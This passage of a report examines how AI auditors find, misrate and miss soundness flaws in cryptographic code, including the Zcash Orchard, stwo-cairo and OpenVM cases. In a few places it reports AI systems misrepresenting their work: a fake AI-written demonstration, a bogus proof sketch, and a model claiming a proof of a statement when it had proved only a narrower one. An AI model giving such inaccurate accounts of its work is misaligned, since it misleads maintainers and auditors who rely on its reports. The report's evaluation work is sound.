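| Verifier let the prover choose a security setting | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Low |
| Check of combined BLS signatures did not require distinct messages | Opus 4.6 with guidance | Medium | High |
| Proof code confused numbers that differed only in sign | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Low |
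| Encryption code could skip validating a pre-shared key | GPT-5.3 with guidance | Medium | Medium (duplicate) |
| Threshold RSA code kept coefficients in 64-bit integers | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption split secrets wrongly for "and" conditions | zkao | Critical | Critical |

None of the seven flaws is credited to the simple prompt, and zkao found the only one that Cloudflare rated Critical. That fits zkSecurity's view that the system around a model matters a great deal, but the comparison was not controlled, because zkao ran later, on projects where the other configurations had already succeeded. zkSecurity says the current version of zkao consistently finds all seven, but its developers knew about the flaws by then and use these experiments to build zkao's test suite.

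The AI's severity ratings matched Cloudflare's for two of the seven flaws, were higher for four and lower for one. The largest gap was over a bug in threshold RSA, which splits a signing key among several holders so that none has all of it. CIRCL computed part of each share in a number format that is exact only up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15. With 100 holders, of whom 27 must cooperate to sign, the calculation can reach 10^52. Rounding then gives holders wrong shares, so signing either fails or relies on shares that don't reconstruct the intended key. The AI rated the bug Critical because the protocol no longer worked correctly. Cloudflare agreed that the bug was real but rated it Low because it judged the likelihood to be low.

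A maintainer without expert help who first dealt with everything the AI rated High or Critical would have started with five flaws, only one of which Cloudflare put in either category. The maintainer would have fixed three flaws that Cloudflare rated Low before adding the missing check on combined signatures, which Cloudflare rated High. Seven flaws are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that an AI can correctly identify flaws and still mislead people about which to fix first.

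*AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) lists four flaws in bron-crypto, and here too the AI's severity ratings were mostly higher than the developer's. It rated three of the flaws higher than Bron Labs did and one the same. Chaliasos and Pham think the AI rates flaws by their worst case because it has no information about which applications call the library. In one case, a check that a point lies on an elliptic curve rejected valid points and accepted invalid ones. This can expose a private key, and the AI rated it High. But the faulty check was in an adapter that bron-crypto's own protocols didn't use, and Bron Labs rated it Medium.

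A maintainer's severity rating is also open to dispute. Cloudflare rated two of the CIRCL flaws Low, though both broke the soundness of a proof that two values share the same hidden exponent. Someone who used that proof to protect something valuable might reasonably have disagreed. Expert review has to consider the particular system that relies on the code, which neither an AI auditor reading a library nor the library's maintainer necessarily knows.

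### False alarms and the cost of checking

The largest published precision figure comes from Anthropic's run of Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals as of 22 May 2026. The model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, so the 90.8% holds for them only if the reviewed candidates were typical. The figure also covers open-source software in general, not cryptographic proof code.

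Other figures are harder to use. According to The Decoder, Cloudflare said it flagged 2,000 bugs with Anthropic's model, 400 of them high or critical, with a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Without the two rates, outsiders can't tell how much lower. zkSecurity describes its CIRCL candidates only as "many", so the seven confirmed flaws don't yield a precision figure. For bron-crypto it reports 30 findings, but Bron Labs fixed 26 of them before zkSecurity could validate them. Dividing the other 4 by 30 would make the AI auditor look much worse than the evidence supports.

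Even when precision is high, people have to check every candidate to separate real vulnerabilities from false alarms. If the 90.8% did apply to Anthropic's unreviewed candidates, about 19,000 would be real and 1,900 would be false alarms. By that date in May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. Some of that gap is ordinary delay, since many reports were recent. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. Precision also counts a trivial flaw the same as a critical one, so it doesn't show how much of the reviewers' time was well spent.

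Public bug bounties are under more strain because anyone can submit a report without filtering it first. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) describes programs filling up with valuable findings, duplicates and worthless AI output. Some organisations respond by closing their programs, which also shuts out people with real flaws to report. Chaliasos expects validation to become the bottleneck in security work. SRLabs, a security consultancy, likewise finds that almost all AI audit output still needs an expert to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw and what harm would follow. Both firms sell expert review, so they have an interest in saying it is needed. However, Chaliasos's firm also sells the AI tool, and the backlog in Anthropic's figures supports the same conclusion.

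A working demonstration sometimes removes most of this burden, as defenders of AI auditing argue. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a flaw in a library for the OpenVM zkVM that people could triage very quickly because the AI had supplied a minimal working demonstration. The CIRCL flaw that Anthropic reported in April is a stronger example, because the person who reported it could confirm it even though they could not have found it or fully explained it. They told Cloudflare that the technical details were somewhat beyond them and that they couldn't be confident in the AI's explanation, but they were very sure the flaw was real because the program that demonstrated it was about as easy to interpret as possible.

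But a demonstration can show only that a flaw exists. All seven flaws in zkSecurity's table were real, yet the AI misjudged the severity of five. A demonstration also can't show whether someone has already reported the flaw, and duplicates are becoming more common as different people run the same models on the same code. And somebody has to read the demonstration closely enough to rule out a fake like the one Luu caught. Chaliasos, whose firm relies on AI-written demonstrations, warns that "even an AI-PoC could be slop".

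The April report also shows how quickly validation work builds up. The flaw was one of five that the same scan had found in CIRCL. The reporter had validated only that one, and offered Cloudflare the choice of receiving the other four immediately, unvalidated, or waiting until someone had checked them.

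## Flaws that AI auditors found in deployed proof systems

In 2026, AI auditors helped find soundness flaws in three deployed systems: Zcash's Orchard circuit, the stwo-cairo proof system behind Starknet, and a library that comes with the OpenVM zkVM. In each case, a dishonest prover could freely choose a value that the code should have fixed, like b1 in the toy range check. The cases differ in how old the flawed code was, who had audited it, and how much of the work a person did.

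### Zcash's Orchard circuit

Zcash keeps its hidden coins in "shielded pools", and Orchard was the newest of these from May 2022 until July 2026. A coin in the pool is called a note. To spend a note, its owner publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the transaction follows the rules, along with a number called a nullifier, which is derived from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. The computers that run the network, called nodes, reject any nullifier that has already been published. They can't link a nullifier to its note, so they can stop double-spending only if the circuit guarantees that each note has exactly one nullifier.

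It does so through the note's address, which determines two points on an elliptic curve, g and pk. These must satisfy

pk = [ivk] g

where [ivk] g means g added to itself ivk times. The secret number ivk is computed from the owner's keys, including the key behind the nullifier. The note fixes both points, so only the correct ivk satisfies the equation, and only the correct keys produce that ivk.

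The circuit computes [ivk] g by looping over the binary digits of ivk, and each pass uses a copy of g that the prover supplies. The circuit required these copies to equal one another, but according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), no constraint required them to equal g. A dishonest prover could use another point throughout the loop and make the equation hold for the wrong keys.

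One note could then have many valid nullifiers, so its owner could spend it many times. The flaw also allowed theft, because someone who knew the contents of another person's note could have authorised spending it with their own key. They might have learned the contents by breaking into wallet software that could view coins but not spend them. Keeping the real spending key on a separate hardware device would not have prevented the theft.

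Orchard's circuit uses a toolkit called halo2, which has one function that writes a value into the circuit and another that also constrains it to equal an existing value. The developers mistakenly used the one that only writes. The same confusion caused the 2019 circomlib flaw. In the test by Kolozyan and colleagues, conventional tools caught all six isolated examples of values assigned but never constrained, but those tools work on Circom, and Orchard's circuit is written in Rust. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) points out that ordinary tests would not have helped either, because an honest prover always makes the two values agree.

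#### The earlier audits

Electric Coin Co., the company developing Zcash at the time, hired two firms to review the upgrade that introduced Orchard. Its announcement, *NU5 security assessments complete*, said that neither had found a serious or critical issue. The security firm NCC Group audited the Orchard code "with the exception of the 'circuit' part", according to *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021). The other firm, QEDIT, included the circuit in a review that ran on and off from April to September 2021. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) says the flaw survived multiple audits, but of the two that Electric Coin Co. commissioned for the launch, only QEDIT's could have found it.

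An AI-assisted audit was also under way just before the discovery. Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes the seven-week project, which covered five Zcash repositories, including those for Orchard and halo2. The firm used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 to collect leads for two to three weeks, then spent the final three weeks on triage and reports. After rejecting many duplicates and false alarms, it confirmed 47 issues, none rated Critical, including 11 in Orchard and 2 in halo2.

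Least Authority sent its final reports on 29 May 2026, the same day that someone else found the Orchard flaw. Least Authority doesn't say whether it had found the flaw too. It probably hadn't, because it had already sent its most serious findings to Zcash developers in interim reports, and the emergency response began only after the other finder reported the flaw.

#### How Hornby found the flaw

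The other report came from Taylor Hornby, a security engineer. Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, had hired Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws in the protocol. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby found the flaw the next day while using the model for a "highly targeted review" of the Orchard circuit.

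Hornby had chosen the circuit to examine and built the software and prompts that directed the model. He also knew the project well and was one of the eight people to whom NCC Group addressed its 2021 report. With the model's help, he then wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced counterfeit coins. The exploit would also have worked on the real network.

BlockSec reports that earlier AI audits of the circuit with older models missed the flaw. It concludes that neither the expert nor the AI would have been enough alone. Those failures suggest that the newer model mattered, but they can't show what Opus 4.8 or Hornby would have found in the same review without the other.

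#### The emergency fix

A verifier checks each proof against a verifying key, which is computed from the circuit's constraints. Adding the constraint B1 = g was a small change to the code, and because the copies already had to equal one another, it forced them all to equal g. But it also changed the verifying key built into every Zcash node. The nodes had to switch to the new key at the same block, or some would have accepted transactions that others rejected.

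Such a change is called a hard fork, because nodes running the old software can't follow the new rules. A soft fork only makes the rules stricter, so old nodes still accept the blocks that upgraded ones produce. The developers used both:

1. A soft fork early on 2 June (UTC) made nodes reject every transaction that used Orchard. This came less than three days after Hornby's report.
2. A hard fork about a day later brought in the corrected circuit and its new key, and Orchard reopened.

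Josh Swihart founded the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers led the repair. He said the soft fork was meant to reduce the risk of an exploit without revealing the full problem (The Block, *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*). Anyone who compared the corrected circuit with the old one could have seen what was missing, so closing the pool before publishing the correction was safer. In its release notes, Zcash (2026) warned miners who hadn't upgraded that the rest of the network would probably reject their blocks.

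The new software checks proofs from before the hard fork against the old key, now labelled insecure, and later proofs against the new one. Old transactions therefore remain valid, including any forged ones.

#### Why nobody can rule out earlier forgeries

The flaw was usable for four years. The advisory states that there is no evidence of exploitation, but double-spending would have left none on the blockchain. A forger only had to choose different private values for the witness, which the proof hides, and the resulting nullifiers look just like honest ones.

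Zcash has an accounting rule, called the turnstile, that limits what can leave a pool to the amount people have openly put in. Wilcox and colleagues write that a forger could have created unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard, while the GitHub Advisory Database says that unlimited inflation of the overall supply was impossible. These accounts are consistent because the turnstile would have stopped a forger from withdrawing more than the pool's recorded balance.

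Suppose users have deposited 100 coins, and a forger makes 30 more and withdraws them. The pool's recorded balance falls to 70, which looks like an ordinary withdrawal. The honest users still hold notes worth 100, and they will discover the shortage only if they try to withdraw more than 70 in total. The last to withdraw will bear the loss. The turnstile therefore protects everyone outside the pool at the expense of those still inside. It wouldn't detect theft, because a thief who takes a real coin creates no surplus. The coin's owner might notice on trying to spend it, but could not easily tell whether the thief had used this flaw or stolen the spending key.

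Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation is unlikely, though they tell users not to rely on their assessment. They argue that many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw, that few people could match Hornby's skill and tools, and that the developers fixed it quickly. The last point applies to only a few days out of four years. The other two carry some weight, but an attacker who found the flaw would have kept quiet, so the failures of people who publish their results only partly indicate who else could have found it.

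They proposed a new pool as a remedy. Zcash activated it, under the name Ironwood, on 28 July 2026 and limited Orchard to withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*. The turnstile prevents more coins from leaving Orchard than people verifiably deposited, so counterfeits can't add to the total supply. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* explains that coins stay in Orchard until their owners move them. According to the digital-asset firm Galaxy, about 3.29 million coins were still in Orchard on 30 July, compared with roughly 410,000 in Ironwood.

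If Orchard's balance runs out while people still hold notes, some notes were counterfeit. But a shortage could stay hidden for good if it is no larger than the value of the notes that are never spent, perhaps because their owners have lost the keys. Later reviews have found no serious flaw in the corrected circuit, and zkSecurity has produced a machine-checked proof about a model of it, but neither can show whether anyone made counterfeits under the old circuit.

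### StarkWare's stwo-cairo

Starknet runs transactions on its own chain and settles them on Ethereum. Instead of rerunning the transactions, Ethereum accepts a proof that they followed the rules. The company StarkWare develops the proof system. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that Starknet held about $400 million of users' assets in early July 2026. Yi Sun co-founded Axiom, the company that develops OpenVM. Axiom had built an AI auditor to check its own code, and in June 2026 it tried the tool on StarkWare's code.

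The flaw was in the lookups that connect stwo-cairo's tables. Its lookup method, LogUp, turns agreement between tables into a question about sums. Suppose the main table relies on the row (3, 1, 4) of an addition table. LogUp encodes the row as a number r and chooses a random challenge α. The main table adds 1/(α − r) to a total, and the addition table subtracts the same amount. If the main table instead recorded the false row (3, 1, 5), encoded as s, the total would be

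1/(α − s) − 1/(α − r)

which is not zero, because s and r differ. With many rows, wrong entries could in principle cancel out, but for a random α the chance is negligible.

The prover reports a sum for each table, and the verifier rejects the proof unless the sums add up to zero. This check works only if the prover is committed to the true sum for every table. For one table, which dealt with memory, the verifier accepted the reported sum without checking it. The code left that sum out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, and nothing else tied it to the table's contents. A dishonest prover could therefore report whatever number made the total zero. The Linea flaw described earlier had the same general cause.

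Axiom's tool uses several agents. Some propose findings, and the system then discards likely false alarms and tries to demonstrate the rest. Sun says the tool ran on its own, with a general instruction to investigate stwo-cairo and no hint about where to look. To confirm the flaw, the tool changed the prover and forged a proof of a multiplication with the wrong answer. Both of stwo-cairo's unmodified verifiers, one in Rust and one in StarkWare's language Cairo, accepted the forgery.

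Axiom reported the flaw on 5 June 2026 with the demonstration and a suggested patch. StarkWare shipped a fix to the live network soon afterwards and paid a bounty. Starknet accepts proofs only from authorised provers, so an outsider would have had to take over one of them to use the flaw. Sun concludes that no user assets were at risk. That is fair for attacks by outsiders, but while the flaw was present, users had to trust the authorised provers, which the proof is meant to make unnecessary.

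#### Axiom's correction

In the first version of this account, published on 27 July, Sun wrote that the flaw had been in stwo-cairo since StarkWare released the source code and that zkSecurity had missed it in an audit. That would have been a clear example of an AI auditor finding a flaw that specialists had missed when they read the code. zkSecurity objected, and Axiom went back to the July 2025 version that zkSecurity had audited.

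The audited version was sound. Its verifier included the memory table's sum in the hash, and further checks tied the sum to the table. About eleven months later, StarkWare's developers reorganised the code without intending to change what it did. They simplified how the verifier stored the reported sums and dropped a length check that the audit had relied on. Axiom dates that change to June 2026, so the flaw was at most five days old when Axiom reported it.

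Sun's corrected post argues instead that even careful developers can introduce a critical flaw after an audit, so AI auditors should check code continuously. The evidence supports this better than the original claim. The flaw was introduced after zkSecurity's audit, so its auditors could not have found it. Some of stwo's circuits also had formal proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the missing protection was in the verifier.

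For at least several days, though, the public record included a false example of a failed human audit. It was corrected because the firm it named knew the old code well enough to notice the error. Accounts of AI findings often claim that a flaw "survived" earlier audits, so it helps to check which version of the code the auditors saw.

### OpenVM's pairing library

zkSecurity's AI auditor, zkao, found the OpenVM flaw (CVE-2026-46669) in Axiom's own code. The affected library, openvm-pairing, is for programs running on OpenVM that need to check other cryptographic evidence, such as Groth16 proofs or BLS signatures. Those checks use pairings, functions that take a point from each of two elliptic-curve groups and return a number in a large finite field. The verifier usually has to check whether a product of pairings equals 1.

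The calculation has two steps. One gives a field element f, and the other raises f to the power h = (p^12 − 1)/r, where p is the prime underlying the field and r is the size of the groups. The product of pairings equals 1 exactly when f^h = 1. Computing that power inside a proof is very expensive, so the prover can supply a non-zero value c for which

f = c^r

If this holds, then f^h = c^(p^12 − 1), which is 1 for every non-zero c in the field. The prover finds the value and the program only confirms that it works, as with the inverse H in the earlier check that x is not zero.

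zkSecurity explains that OpenVM used a faster version from a paper by Novakovic and Eagen. The prover supplies a second value, u, and the program checks

f · u = c^λ

where λ is a fixed multiple of r. This version is safe only if u comes from a smaller field inside the large one. Any non-zero u in that smaller field satisfies u^h = 1, so it drops out when both sides are raised to the power h, and f^h still has to be 1. OpenVM confirmed that c was not zero but never checked where u came from. A dishonest prover could choose a u from the large field that balanced the equation for any f, and a false pairing check would pass. The library could also do the full calculation, but it used that only when the fast check failed.

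OpenVM's core worked correctly. A zkVM guarantees that a program ran as written, and this program's code accepted a bad u. A fuzzer that looks for proofs of executions that never happened, like the one that found the RISC Zero flaw, would have missed this flaw because the execution did happen. Only programs that used the pairing library were exposed, but they could include important ones, such as a bridge between blockchains that releases funds after checking a Groth16 proof inside OpenVM.

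#### The scans that came first

zkSecurity began by running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 on OpenVM, with a simple prompt and then with written guidance from its experts. When Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out, it ran them too. The models reported several findings as High or Critical. The observations about the code were accurate, but people who checked them found none that an attacker could exploit, and downgraded them all to informational.

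The firm had planned to use zkao only where a plain model had already found a real flaw, which would have meant stopping there. It made an exception, and zkao returned many findings after more than nine and a half hours. Staff didn't have time to study them all in depth, but the pairing flaw stood out on a quick pass. zkao had written a detailed report and a small demonstration, and OpenVM's maintainers agreed with its Critical rating.

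zkSecurity blames the earlier failures on the complexity of zkVMs. Two parts can each be secure and still be insecure when combined, so it isn't enough to have one agent read each folder and list bugs. That may be true in general, but it doesn't fit this flaw especially well. The missing check belonged in the pairing function itself, and the rule it broke was in a published paper. By the firm's own account, the part of zkao that found the flaw compares code with the research behind it. Anthropic's study of logic bugs offers a simpler explanation, since there the same model found nearly twice as many bugs by code review once it had been given the rule. zkSecurity also doesn't say which model zkao was using, so a better model could explain some of the difference.

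OpenVM stores an element of the large field as six coefficients, and the element belongs to the smaller field only if three of them are zero. Version 1.6.0 fixed the flaw by adding three comparisons that check this, and zkSecurity believes that all of OpenVM's partners have upgraded. Unlike the Zcash fix, this one didn't require a network to agree on a new rule at a particular block, but anyone with a program built on the old library had to rebuild it. zkSecurity doesn't report how long the flaw had existed or whether a human auditor had ever reviewed the library, so there is no basis for saying that human auditors missed it.

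### Comparing the three cases

| | Orchard | stwo-cairo | OpenVM pairing library |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code protected | Each note is spent once, by its owner | Validity of Starknet's transactions | Checks of proofs and signatures inside OpenVM programs |
| Missing check | Loop uses the address's own point | Prover is committed to one table's true sum | Prover's value u lies in the smaller field |
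| Age when reported | Four years | At most five days | Not published |
| Human audits of the flawed code | QEDIT, 2021 | None known; zkSecurity audited an earlier, sound version | None named |
| Expert steering | Heavy: Hornby chose the circuit and built the setup | None during the run, but specialists built the tool | Specialists built the tool and chose to run it after other scans failed |
| Confirmation | Counterfeit coins on a private test network | Forged proof accepted by both unmodified verifiers | AI-written demonstration, checked by people |
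| Fix | Pool closed, then new verifying key by hard fork | Patch to the live network | Three comparisons added in version 1.6.0 |

The findings are good evidence that AI auditors can now help find severe flaws in this kind of code. They include a Fiat–Shamir error, in stwo-cairo, as well as missing constraints in circuits. Practitioners surveyed by Kolozyan and colleagues thought tools already handled missing constraints fairly well, but only a quarter considered tools adequate for Fiat–Shamir errors.

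These findings are much weaker evidence that AI auditors are better than human ones. Orchard is the only case in which a human audit is known to have covered the flawed code and missed the flaw, and the two sides worked under very different conditions. QEDIT reviewed the proof system, the protocol, its cryptographic building blocks and the circuit, all before launch. Hornby concentrated on the circuit, with five more years of published mistakes to learn from and a model that was one day old. A fair comparison would give both sides the same code, instructions and time. It would also test the model without Hornby, since otherwise the AI gets credit for his knowledge.

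Even the scans that ran unattended drew on knowledge that experts had supplied beforehand. Axiom's agents can consult a private database of real flaws and past false alarms from reviews of OpenVM, and zkSecurity built its auditors' working methods into zkao. zkSecurity's earlier scans of OpenVM suggest that an ordinary coding model wouldn't get the same results on a zkVM.

In the stwo-cairo case, the AI auditor's advantage was that it can run again whenever the code changes. A human audit covers one version of the code, and few clients would pay for another after every refactor. But a test could also have caught this flaw. Much like Axiom's demonstration, it would have recorded a wrong result and chosen the memory table's sum to bring the total back to zero, then checked that the verifier rejected the proof. The test would have passed on the version that zkSecurity audited and failed after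 the refactor.

The largest gap in the evidence is the unreported number of scans that found nothing. Axiom doesn't say how many other systems its auditor has examined. One critical flaw in three systems would be a very different record from one in a hundred, but the published account would read the same. The unsuccessful scans of OpenVM are public because a later one succeeded, and BlockSec's remark about older models and Orchard is public for the same reason. If the flaws had not been found, those scans would have looked like clean reports.

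The firms that could supply the missing numbers sell AI audits or promote their own AI tools, and some of them do business with each other. zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* lists a June 2026 audit of OpenVM 2.0 for Axiom, and Sun commented on zkSecurity's account of the OpenVM flaw before it was published. The maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaws, so these interests don't cast doubt on them. But the public record depends on what the firms choose to report, and they have little reason to publish a scan that found nothing.

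## What AI auditors miss and what a clean report shows

When an AI auditor finds nothing, either the code has no serious flaws or the auditor missed them. Judging which is more likely requires an estimate of the auditor's recall, and the most direct way to get one is to test AI auditors on code with known flaws.

### Trials on Monad's code

Category Labs develops the Monad blockchain and has been formally verifying the blockchain's riskiest parts since early 2025, using a proof-checking tool called Rocq. Between January and June 2026, its staff also gave language models some of the original, flawed designs and code to see whether the models would find the flaws the company already knew about.

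Most of the flaws broke the rule that every transaction Monad's network accepts must be able to pay its fee when the network executes it. If one can't, execution stops and the chain halts. The network accepts transactions before it has finished executing the previous few blocks, so it uses a slightly outdated balance to check whether the sender can pay the fee. To compensate, the design reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account.

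The check in the first design document covered only the sending account's balance. But a transaction from Bob can run code that empties Alice's account, leaving nothing to pay for her next transaction. Category Labs calls this a simple bug in hindsight, but Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in a trial on 5 June 2026. The model did find another flaw in the same document, which the company thinks may be subtler.

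A later proposal would have let users choose their own reserve. For a few blocks after a user raised it, the network could have accepted a transaction that was unable to pay. Category Labs tried this flaw on several models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Review without a proof | Work involving a Rocq proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Found, but only when asked for a counterexample |
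| March | GPT-5.4 | Found | Not reported |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed, and reported false flaws | Found by reading an old proof of a different design |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | Not reported |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models found by plain review what their predecessors had found only with the help of a proof.

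The most informative trial concerned a flaw in Monad's C++ code. Developers wrote the balance check while colleagues were changing how the software reads balances, and the check didn't account for the change. The flaw crashed one computer on a test network, and the company fixed it long before launch. Opus 4.8 failed to find it in repeated trials with the code and the design document. The staff then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch. The model produced a bogus proof sketch, but when they asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the flaw.

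Having the rule helped, as in Anthropic's study of logic bugs, but in this trial it wasn't enough until someone also asked the model to break it. Category Labs has seen models spend days trying to prove a false statement and then find a counterexample immediately when told to look for one. In this trial, the request also gave the model a second attempt, which may account for some of the improvement.

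Opus 4.8 also missed a memory read that the C++ standard leaves undefined, even though the staff had told it to look for that kind of error. It found a flaw in an unrelated function instead.

Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that newer models may have seen its earlier proofs or discussions in training. Such exposure could explain some of the successes but not the misses, and the company had never discussed the two C++ flaws with Anthropic's models before. But the company published these flaws, which formal verification had caught or would have caught, to show what models overlook, so the trials can't show what share of ordinary flaws models would find.

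### Tests with more flaws and more runs

*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a larger experiment, on hardware designs for post-quantum cryptography. In six sessions, the researchers gave AI reviewers a whole flawed design and a plain request to review it. The reviewers found one missing check in the part that verifies signatures in only three sessions, and another in only one. When the request included claims about what the design should guarantee, they found both in all six sessions. Because those claims pointed towards the flawed parts, the researchers had chosen the plain request in advance as their main measure.

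The researchers also planted new flaws, each a random one-line change that still passed the functional tests, and told the reviewers which part of the design to examine. Recall varied too much between parts for a single figure to describe it. All 20 sessions on the signature-checking part found the planted flaw, but only 3 of 20 did in another part. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that most of the flaws in the signature-checking part were right beside a comment stating the rule they broke, while in the other part the nearest such comment was 13 to 59 lines away.

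EVMbench is a public benchmark of 120 flaws from past audits of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on blockchains. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and OtterSec released it in February 2026. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that the best AI auditor detected 45.6% of the flaws and that detection results were unstable. A single scan can therefore miss a flaw that the same auditor would have reported in another run.

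Both the flaws and the marking in EVMbench have drawn criticism. All 120 flaws came from public reports, which may have been in the models' training data. To avoid this, the follow-up study added 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, reviewed the benchmark and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. An AI auditor that correctly ignored those four would have lost marks. OpenZeppelin sells audits, and BlockSec, which has ties to the follow-up study, sells security services, so both firms have a commercial interest in how AI auditors compare with their own work.

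There appears to be no public benchmark of this kind for zero-knowledge code, only private ones such as zkao's test suite. The 22 reproducible flaws in zkbugs would be an obvious starting point for a public one, but newer models may have trained on them.

*MobileCybench* (2026) offers a way to test for flaws that nobody has listed. It contains 495 automatic checks for 13 Android apps. Each check describes something an attacker should never be able to do, and an AI agent scores by doing it. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Agents with source code triggered 32.8% of the checks, but that figure measures recall only if every check can be triggered. A zkVM version could ask agents to prove particular false statements and count the proofs that the verifier accepts. For hand-written circuits, somebody would first have to write down what each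 circuit should enforce.

### Flaws in written proofs

Cryptographers also prove on paper that protocols are secure, and code that follows a flawed paper can repeat its mistake, as happened with the Frozen Heart vulnerabilities. An AI auditor reading such a proof can't confirm a suspected flaw by running code, so an expert has to judge whether the assumptions are adequate, whether each step follows and whether the probability bounds are right.

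*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes A0, a system for auditing cryptographic proofs. A0 relies on three documents, which the researchers call books. An audit playbook guides the search, an answerbook lists the known flaws in each test case, and a grading playbook sets out how much credit a report deserves. Together they define the score that A0 learns from.

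When A0 reports something that isn't in the answerbook, the report might be a mistake or a real flaw that the people who compiled the answers missed. Experts decide which it is and revise the answerbook accordingly. This is a sensible way to avoid penalising an auditor for finding new flaws, but it makes a recall score depend on which edition of the answerbook the graders used. Nobody can score A0 on flaws that both it and the experts have missed.

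Other work shows that language models can find real errors in proofs. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, reports that Google Research used its Gemini model as an adversarial reviewer and found a flaw in a paper on short cryptographic proofs that human readers had missed. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers by having AI agents rewrite them in Lean. On four papers with an answer key written in advance, 17 of its 19 verdicts matched the expected answer or an alternative that the key allowed. The same model working alone also found the published errors, but it missed problems in the longest paper and sometimes reported that it had proved a paper's statement when it had proved a narrower one. An auditor that narrows a claim in this way may give a clean report on the original claim without having checked it.

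Few publications describe failed attempts. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) is an exception. It reports that an AI workflow found failures in eight published cryptographic constructions and found no attack on three other targets. Naskrecki warns that even for those three, the guarantees are narrower than a reader might assume.

### How much a clean report lowers the risk

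Suppose 50 out of 100 codebases contain a serious flaw. An auditor with a recall of 80% catches 40 of the flawed ones and passes the other 10. It also passes the 50 sound ones, assuming people have removed any false alarms. Of the 60 codebases with clean reports, 10 are flawed, or about 17%.

In general, if p is the probability of a serious flaw before the audit and r is the auditor's recall, the probability after a clean report is

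p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Here r means the chance that the auditor catches a serious flaw if the code has one.

| Recall | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 76% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 17% |

A clean report from a weak auditor barely changes the estimated risk of a flaw. In the hardware experiment, reviewers caught 3 of 20 planted flaws in one part of the design. At that detection rate, a clean report would lower a 50% risk only to 46%.

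The starting probability that the code contains a bug is also uncertain. Years of wide use without trouble are weaker evidence of safety than people often assume. In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that people reported severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code several times more often in 2026 than before. For old cryptographic code that few people could read, a low starting estimate needs better support than the absence of known attacks.

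### Audits that miss the same flaws

A second audit can help a lot if its misses are independent of the first auditor's. If it also has a recall of 80%, it catches 8 of the 10 flawed codebases that got through. That leaves 2 flawed codebases among the 52 with two clean reports, or about 4%. But if the second auditor misses the same 10, the probability that a codebase with two clean reports is flawed stays at 17%.

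AI auditors can share blind spots even when they come from different companies. *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026), a paper on post-quantum encryption, describes using models from Anthropic and Mistral to check work done with ChatGPT. It says this isn't statistically independent evidence, because model families "can share data and failure modes". Panels of language models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a paper by Kohli titled *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

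zkSecurity scanned OpenVM with four models from two companies, and none of the scans produced an exploitable finding. zkao later found the flaw in the pairing library. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of catching that flaw, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time. This one case can't prove that the models shared a blind spot, since each may have had low recall on a codebase this complex. Either way, the four scans were much weaker evidence that the code was secure than one might expect.

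Running the same auditor again helps when its misses are partly due to chance. In the hardware experiment, one of six plain reviews found the unchecked values in the signature code. If each session had an independent one-in-six chance of finding the flaw, at least one of six sessions would find it about two-thirds of the time. More runs help little when the model lacks something it needs. Opus 4.8 kept missing the flaw in Monad's balance check until the staff changed what they gave it and what they asked for.

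Even a small blind spot shared by all models limits how much repeated AI audits can reduce risk. Suppose that no current model can find one in ten serious flaws. If the code has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw before any audit, no number of clean AI audits can bring that chance below about 9%. Reducing it further requires a different kind of check, such as a human expert, a fuzzer or a formal proof.

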